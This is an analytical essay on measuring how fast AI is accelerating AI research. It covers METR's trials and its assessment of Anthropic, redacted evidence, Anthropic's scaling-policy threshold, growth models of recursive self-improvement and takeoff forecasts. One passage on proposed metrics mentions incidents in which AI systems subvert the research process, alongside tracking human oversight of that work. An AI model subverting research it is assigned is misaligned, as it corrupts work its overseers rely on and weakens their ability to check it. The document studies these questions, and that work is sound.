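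METR believes the true saving was larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has two tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, the first takes two hours and the second takes nine. AI saves 45% of the time across both tasks, but if the developer submits only the second to the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

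Even the submitted tasks were hard to compare. Some developers abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable".

One solution is to give every participant AI and vary the model. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight active working hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

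Participants have less reason to refuse such a trial, and they can't choose tasks that suit them. But the result measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, so the uplift compared with no AI remains unknown. The task also has a clear numerical goal and quick feedback, which are the conditions where agents do best. A researcher who spends half the week deciding what to try next would probably gain less.

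## Measuring acceleration at an AI company

Surveys, code counts and trials start with individual researchers, so someone still has to work out how their extra speed affects the whole company. Another approach is to measure how quickly the company's models have been improving. This avoids most of the assumptions about how code becomes research, but progress can speed up for reasons other than the use of AI.

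### Dividing one slope by another

The calculation needs a capability score and a date for each model, plus a break date when the pace may have changed. An analyst fits one straight line to the scores before the break and another to the scores after it. If the first line rises by b₁ points a year and the second by b₂, the acceleration is

b₂ / b₁.

The rate of progress rose from 15 points a year before the break to 29 after it, so one year now brings as much progress as about 1.9 years did before.

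To estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused, analysts need a third slope, b₀, the pace the company would now have without AI assistance. The R&D speedup is b₂/b₀, which equals the acceleration only if nothing else changed at the break. Nobody can observe b₀, so analysts have to estimate it from other evidence.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applies this method to data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.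 Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

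Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives about 1.3 to 3, but that range is METR's looser judgement of which values wouldn't surprise it. When METR changed how it analysed the data, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The bottom of that range is outside the 95% interval, so the choice of method can matter more than random scatter around the lines.

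When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first is right, the true acceleration is closer to 1.4. If the second is right, including other companies' models could distort the scale, and 1.9 might be the better estimate. Testing every company's models on newly written tasks would help settle this.

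### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and considers that figure substantially uncertain. The 80% applies to the increase in pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and AI would account for 0.72 of it. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace, which makes the R&D speedup 1.9/1.18, or 1.6. The same calculation with other figures gives:

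| Acceleration | Share due to AI | Pace without AI | R&D speedup |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.36 | 2.1 |

Even if Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, AI alone hasn't necessarily doubled the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it would have doubled the pace only if the total acceleration were near the top of the confidence interval.

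A speedup of 1.6 is roughly consistent with the estimates from Anthropic's code output. Kwa's conversion implies a researcher uplift of about 2.4, and Greenblatt's extra step for training compute raises this to about 3.3. Cotra (2026) arrives at a much higher figure, about 10, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Cotra assumes that AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Training compute hasn't grown faster, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, the uplift in labour must be the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Cotra then raises the figure to about 10 because researchers have already found many of the easier ideas. This is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff have informally reported, but such reports have been unreliable before.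 Assuming a 1.6-fold speedup in overall progress instead of a doubling would lower the estimate considerably.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. The estimated speedup therefore comes mostly from AI working with people.

### Whether Mythos was a single jump

A fitted slope can rise without a lasting change in pace. Suppose Anthropic's scores had kept rising by 15 points a year, apart from one 8-point jump halfway through the year after the break. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 27 points, an apparent acceleration by a factor of 1.8.

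Claude Mythos Preview, which arrived about halfway through the later period, could have been such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. If Anthropic used more compute for it than the usual trend, progress could slow again once compute returned to that trend.

Mowshowitz grants that a single jump, with no other change in pace, could explain the progress of the public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible because they kept improving quickly after Mythos. Adding the recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

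But a jump could explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data quite well. If that is right, some of the 1.9 is a one-time gain, though most of the acceleration remains.

The chart's data points are also not all independent. Two of the internal models share dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two saved versions of the same trained model. Each pair differs by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the later rate. A confidence interval that treats the two models in a pair as independent will be too narrow.

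With so few models, one unusual score at the end of the series also has a large effect. If the later year had eight evenly spaced models and the last one scored 4 points too high, that error would add about 2.3 points a year to the slope and 0.15 to the ratio.

An analyst who splits the data where the chart bends most sharply will tend to exaggerate the acceleration, much as a loop exaggerates the score of its luckiest edit. METR also acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. But Claude was already increasing Anthropic's code output during 2025. If that sped up research before October, the earlier slope includes some help from AI, and the comparison understates AI's total effect.

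### A change in training could look the same

AI progress had accelerated once, before coding agents were good enough to be a likely cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks and an index based on the machine-learning programming test WeirdML V2.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. A flexible curve can fit past data well without predicting anything, so the researchers tested each curve's predictions. They fitted it to early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one observation and repeated.

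Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, and one for non-reasoning models. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as they had for non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

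WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

Epoch AI's split has an advantage over METR's because it is based on model type and doesn't require choosing a break date. But companies introduced reasoning at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and gave models more computing time to answer, so the analysis can't separate the effects of these changes.

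The same explanation might apply to Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues in a comment on METR's findings that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up then, but their progress roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company seems to have had one acceleration of about the same size. Anthropic's could be the delayed effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, with coding agents contributing much less than METR thinks.

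This is a serious objection to attributing most of the change to AI assistance, and METR partly accepts it. METR says factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason progress is still fast now. That could be true if the initial benefit of reinforcement learning has faded. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the benefit will shrink once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, because that share can't keep growing as quickly. If Anthropic has already reached that point and its models are still improving quickly, AI assistance is an obvious candidate explanation.

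It is hard for outsiders to judge whether this has happened. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has greatly increased research labour, but attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning making AI easier to improve.

Future models should help separate the two explanations. A one-time change in training would put progress on a steeper straight line. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps getting stronger, the line should continue to bend upward, unless compute shortages or harder research problems offset the help. Further acceleration would therefore be stronger evidence for METR's view than a straight line would be against it.

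### Compute, tuning and task selection

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had access to compute figures for different kinds of training, so this conclusion is more reliable than an outside guess about the size of Mythos. But companies also use compute for experiments, and increasing that compute could speed up research even if training compute grew at its usual rate. A fuller public account would give separate figures for training compute, experiment compute and staff.

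Tuning models to benchmarks is another possible cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise AECI relative to Epoch AI's independent results. Such tuning can't easily explain the whole change, because nostalgebraist finds the same late-2025 break in the ordinary ECI. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

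The results also apply only to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit from its summary and reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. The three Epoch AI measures that show acceleration also consist mostly of programming and maths, where software can check answers automatically and companies can use the results for training.

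Progress on less tidy work may be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the task lengths that models can complete 80% of the time. Estimates derived from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend.

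The gap in task length doesn't by itself contradict METR, since two measures can differ by a factor of 33 and still grow at the same rate. The slower growth matters more because it suggests that an acceleration in AECI may overstate the acceleration in useful research ability. However, four months at another company is too little evidence to say by how much.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

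Estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they could show whether Anthropic was getting more capability from the same compute. Without them, readers can assess the AECI trend but have to trust METR's judgement about its cause.

Mowshowitz infers that METR's private case is stronger than its public one, which may be true. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations very uncertain. Publishing all the evidence might therefore make METR's judgement easier to check without resolving the disagreement.

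METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. This doesn't affect the AECI calculation, but it leaves an important question about the company's priorities unanswered.

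### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether the acceleration has reached a factor of two matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra describes two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the July 2026 version:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
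- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR agreed with that conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It found the evidence in the report inadequate. METR thought the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

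By August, acceleration short of full automation had become the main question. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

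METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

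Cotra has a reasonable case under the policy's wording, which counts expected as well as observed progress and doesn't require AI to double the pace on its own. However, AECI covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared recent progress with a 19-month trend, which may differ from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so there is little point in arguing about whether the factor is 1.97 or 2.03. An early warning is useful only if a company acts before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic would do better to specify in advance which measure and baseline it will use, and how likely a doubling has to be before it acts.

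### Measures that outsiders could track

Companies could make later assessments less dependent on one index by reporting several kinds of data regularly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and how well people oversee the work. These are the ones most relevant to acceleration:

| Metric | What it can help to show | Main limitation for measuring progress |
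|---|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | Which research tasks agents can do | Staff may not use agents for those tasks |
| Randomised human–AI comparisons | How much AI changes results | Trials are expensive and cover few tasks |
| Staff surveys | Where people think AI helps | People often misjudge their own speed |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work people have handed to AI | The handed-over work may matter little |
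| Headcount and compute distribution | Whether other inputs explain faster progress | Inputs alone don't measure results |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines | Wasted compute also raises the share |

The proposal also covers incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and reviews of how many errors people missed. These matter for safety even if research isn't speeding up, because agents could make a company's work less reliable without making it faster.

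Most of these metrics measure automation, which the UK AI Security Institute's primer distinguishes from recursive self-improvement. A company could hand nearly all its coding to agents without finding better training methods any sooner.

OpenAI's internal measures of activity diverged widely, according to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026). Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and a naive reading of the trend in lines of code would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 takes the slow growth in experiments as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have brought a similar speedup.

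But the number of experiments is also a measure of activity. If compute limits how many experiments a team can run, AI could help by making each one more informative while the number stays the same. A company could also run twice as many and learn nothing useful from the extra ones.

Randomised comparisons are the best of the proposed metrics for showing that AI caused an improvement, if they score the quality of the research as well as the time it took. To measure progress across the company, it also needs to track how much compute its training methods need to reach a fixed score on unseen tasks. If that amount starts falling faster while staff numbers and experiment compute grow at their usual rates, research is probably speeding up. Tokens, lines of code and experiment counts can then help explain the change.

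Companies may be unwilling to publish such data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but totals could hide a rapid acceleration at one company, so an auditor would still need to see each company's figures.

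## What the measurements imply for takeoff forecasts

Takeoff is a period when AI progress speeds up far beyond its historical pace because AI systems do a growing share of the research. Definitions differ in how much speed they require. GovAI defines an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses a milder threshold, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. A company can double its pace once without crossing that threshold, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't settle whether a takeoff has begun.

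### The growth model

Most of these forecasts build on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of A is then

g = k × L^λ × A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as A rises.

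While people do all the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI can do it, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Doubling A then doubles L, and if compute stays fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to

A^(λ − β).

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β. As A rises, growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

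Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, since A measures efficiency, not intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same distinction. A more intelligent system might do work that no number of copies of a weaker one could do, in which case the model is too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic because it omits experiments and any tasks that still need people.

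### How uncertain r is

If software efficiency (A) has been growing at a steady rate, the extra research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as the average growth of its inputs (human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers), weighted by spending.

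Public figures for these inputs vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that include 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for all techniques together. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. There are no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI researchers. If total effort tripled every year, r would be 0.83 (ln 2.5/ln 3) with the lower efficiency figure and 2.1 with the higher one, and these values imply opposite outcomes.

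GovAI cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, but acknowledges that the data are limited and the assumptions simplified. It calculates that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

That date depends on more than r. Solving the equation above gives 0.9/((λ − β)g) years for the pace to rise tenfold, where g is the growth rate when AI takes over the research. With λ = 1, the times are:

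| Growth in efficiency at the start | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threefold a year | 4.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Tenfold a year | 2.3 years | 0.8 years |

A forecaster could therefore be right that r is above 1 and still be wrong by four years about when the acceleration becomes dramatic.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, earlier studies found that software progress would not accelerate if only people did the research. One of these was a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Acceleration therefore depends on how much useful labour AI adds.

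### Where churn enters

Suppose a share w of AI labour produces only churn, leaving (1 − w)L of useful labour. If w is constant, the growth rate is lower by a factor of (1 − w)^λ, but the exponent λ − β is the same. A company that always wasted half of its AI labour would progress more slowly but still accelerate.

A wasted share that grows with A can change the outcome. To illustrate, let λ = 1 and β = 0.8, which makes the exponent +0.2, so growth accelerates. Now suppose that useful labour rises only as A^0.7, because better software produces more AI labour but a smaller part of it does any good. The exponent becomes 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and growth slows. This table gives the growth rate as A rises, relative to a starting rate of 1 with no waste:

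| Case | A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No waste | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| Half of labour always wasted | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Useful labour rises as A^0.7 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the useful share of labour falls to 50% and then 25%. By the end, the company has 100 times its initial AI labour and 25 times its initial useful labour, but its progress has slowed by more than a third.

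These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how the wasted share changes as models improve. It could fall, since better models may choose better experiments. Agents write longer code than a job needs, and with coding agents, firms produced 30% more code but finished at most 12% more tasks. Those results show waste at one point in time, which affects only the speed in this model.

Other problems with improvement loops would affect different parts of the model. Technical debt would raise β, because each improvement would make the next one harder to add. Overfitting would make A look larger than it is, so the model would predict extra labour that never appears.

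### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

The tenfold researcher uplift that Cotra infers from a doubled pace at Anthropic depends on several assumptions. The first step separates algorithms from training compute. If training compute used to contribute q times as much to progress as algorithms did, and total progress speeds up by a factor s with no change in compute growth, then algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

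m = s + q(s − 1).

Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 for a doubled pace corresponds to a q between 0.5 and 1. The next step gives labour an exponent of 0.5, so the uplift must be m².

Both steps are sensitive to their inputs. The lower half of this table replaces the doubling with a speedup of 1.7. This is the speedup over the old pace if METR is right that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. (The 1.6 given earlier is relative to the pace Anthropic would now have without AI.) The last three columns show the uplift needed for different labour exponents.

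| Speedup due to AI (s) | q | Algorithms faster by (m) | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 39 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 19 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.05 | 11 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

If the exponent on labour is low, a large increase in labour is needed to explain the speedup, so the estimate of current uplift is high, but further labour will achieve less. With an exponent of 0.3, another tenfold rise in labour would only double the pace of algorithmic progress, compared with a fivefold increase at 0.7. A very high estimate of today's uplift therefore does not necessarily mean that a takeoff is coming.

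Cotra's last step raises the estimate to about 10 to allow for easy ideas running out sooner. Under the standard model, this correction could be much larger. Suppose r is 1.5 and algorithms had been improving threefold a year. After six months at 2.5 times that rate, sustaining the faster pace would take three times as much labour as at the start, so the uplift would have to rise from about 6 to about 19. That is well above even the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. If progress really has doubled, either ideas are running out more slowly than the model assumes or something besides AI labour is contributing.

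Davidson argues that if AI labour didn't cause the speedup, then AI progress has become easier for a given amount of effort, unless hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up. Either explanation, AI labour or easier progress, makes the feedback loop look stronger than it did a year ago.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra writes in a subtitle that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The condition matters more than the date, because a single doubling of the pace is consistent with both compounding growth and a one-time improvement followed by steady progress, which lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

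In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been increasing.

Cotra's tenfold uplift gives a similar result. Anthropic's internal index has been rising by about 29 points a year, and going from no uplift to tenfold over 29 points would mean growth of about 8% per point. The two indexes aren't identical, and the 15% threshold depends on r, but even a tenfold uplift may not be enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute.

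Davidson thinks the METR assessment makes an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, mainly because about two years' worth of progress on the index brought much more research labour than he had expected. But he considers the evidence far from overwhelming and says it "could still go either way".

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

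Three of their simpler methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress further. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. Extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028, and extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs gives late 2027. The straight-line result is hard for sceptics to dismiss, because even steady progress would bring full automation soon if the recent pace lasts. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence, because they rely heavily on recent data from the same company.

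Lifland and colleagues' full growth model is sensitive to small changes in the speedup data. When they kept only the simulations with an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because this implied slower growth than most of those simulations had.

### Compute and the time each cycle takes

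More AI researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate without more compute. In another model, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest AI systems, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so extra labour does almost nothing without extra compute.

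Values in between put a ceiling on the speedup. If labour and compute each have a weight of one-half and compute stays on its usual trend, unlimited labour could speed up research by at most:

- 2 times if σ is 0.5
- 4 times if σ is 2/3
- 16 times if σ is 0.8

Under these assumptions, σ can be as low as 0.5 if AI labour has already made Anthropic's algorithms improve slightly less than twice as fast, but not if the factor is 2.5.

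Davidson uses the same kind of reasoning to reject the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, since progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. He finds it more plausible that compute caps the speedup at several times today's pace, but the evidence doesn't test that possibility. His argument is also weakened because compute for experiments could have grown faster even though training compute did not.

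GovAI's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, and that better research could improve those predictions. But some algorithms may only show their value in very large models. Davidson reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but METR wasn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

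Time is a separate limit. Improvement is continuous in the growth model, but an AI system has to finish training before it can help build the next one. Ord proves that progress can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each cycle shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large each improvement is.

In a toy example from Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so speed would become infinite after four years. If no cycle could take less than three months, the first four doublings would take three years and nine months. Speed would then keep doubling every three months. Growth would still be extremely fast, at sixteenfold a year, but the doubling time would stop shrinking. GovAI notes that the longest training runs currently take three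 months or more, although companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

### The case against a takeoff soon

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Since the model is the same, most of the difference must come from the inputs. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's data, while Cunningham and colleagues use the uplift that engineers report, which is probably too high. Naam published his estimate in September, before METR published evidence of a sustained acceleration at Anthropic. That evidence weakens one of his arguments, which was that no such acceleration was visible.

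Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could end early. If training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's compute to zero would only halve the total. Similarly, a GPU program that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Improvement loops do best on work that a computer can check quickly, so they may produce a burst of progress that stops once the remaining problems need judgement.

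The same uneven progress could also produce a narrow acceleration. AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at the broader work that matters to the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the ability to optimise algorithms, so progress on research benchmarks could accelerate while most other jobs changed at about the usual rate.

### The forecasting record

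As Naam acknowledges, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, including those who follow the field full-time. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7 speedup they now infer for November.

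This record of forecasts that were too low is a good reason to expect capabilities to arrive earlier than most people predict. It is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over the research, because a steady trend that was steeper than expected would have produced the same errors. Naam, who expects very rapid progress but no explosion, accepts that his own forecast could also be too low.

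### Which measurements should change a forecast

A higher capability score should mostly change the expected date of full automation. A measurement changes the odds of a takeoff after that date only if it gives evidence about whether the feedback loop is strong enough to cause one.

The most useful number would be the gain in research productivity from each step in capability. Improver tests on successive models, with equal budgets and the same starting system, could estimate it without relying on staff beliefs. A rise from 9% per point to well over 15% would be a strong reason to expect acceleration, while several generations at 9% would be strong evidence against it.

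Self-reported uplift is a weaker substitute for measured uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift to time horizons for forecasting automation, because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace human programmers. They estimate how quickly the gain from AI doubles and extend that trend. If staff always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time will be right, but the forecast will be one doubling time too early. But if staff exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, the doubling time will be wrong too.

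Narrowing the range for r requires data that only companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, data and the different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could also disclose how often methods that work in small experiments still work in full training runs. If they usually do, limited compute is less likely to stop an acceleration.

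The important measurement for churn is the trend in the useful share of AI labour. A company could sample the changes its agents made each quarter and check, a few months later, how many still improved results on unseen tasks. In the illustration above, growth slowed because the useful share halved with every tenfold gain in efficiency. A decline that steep would show up within a year or two at the rates of progress companies now report.
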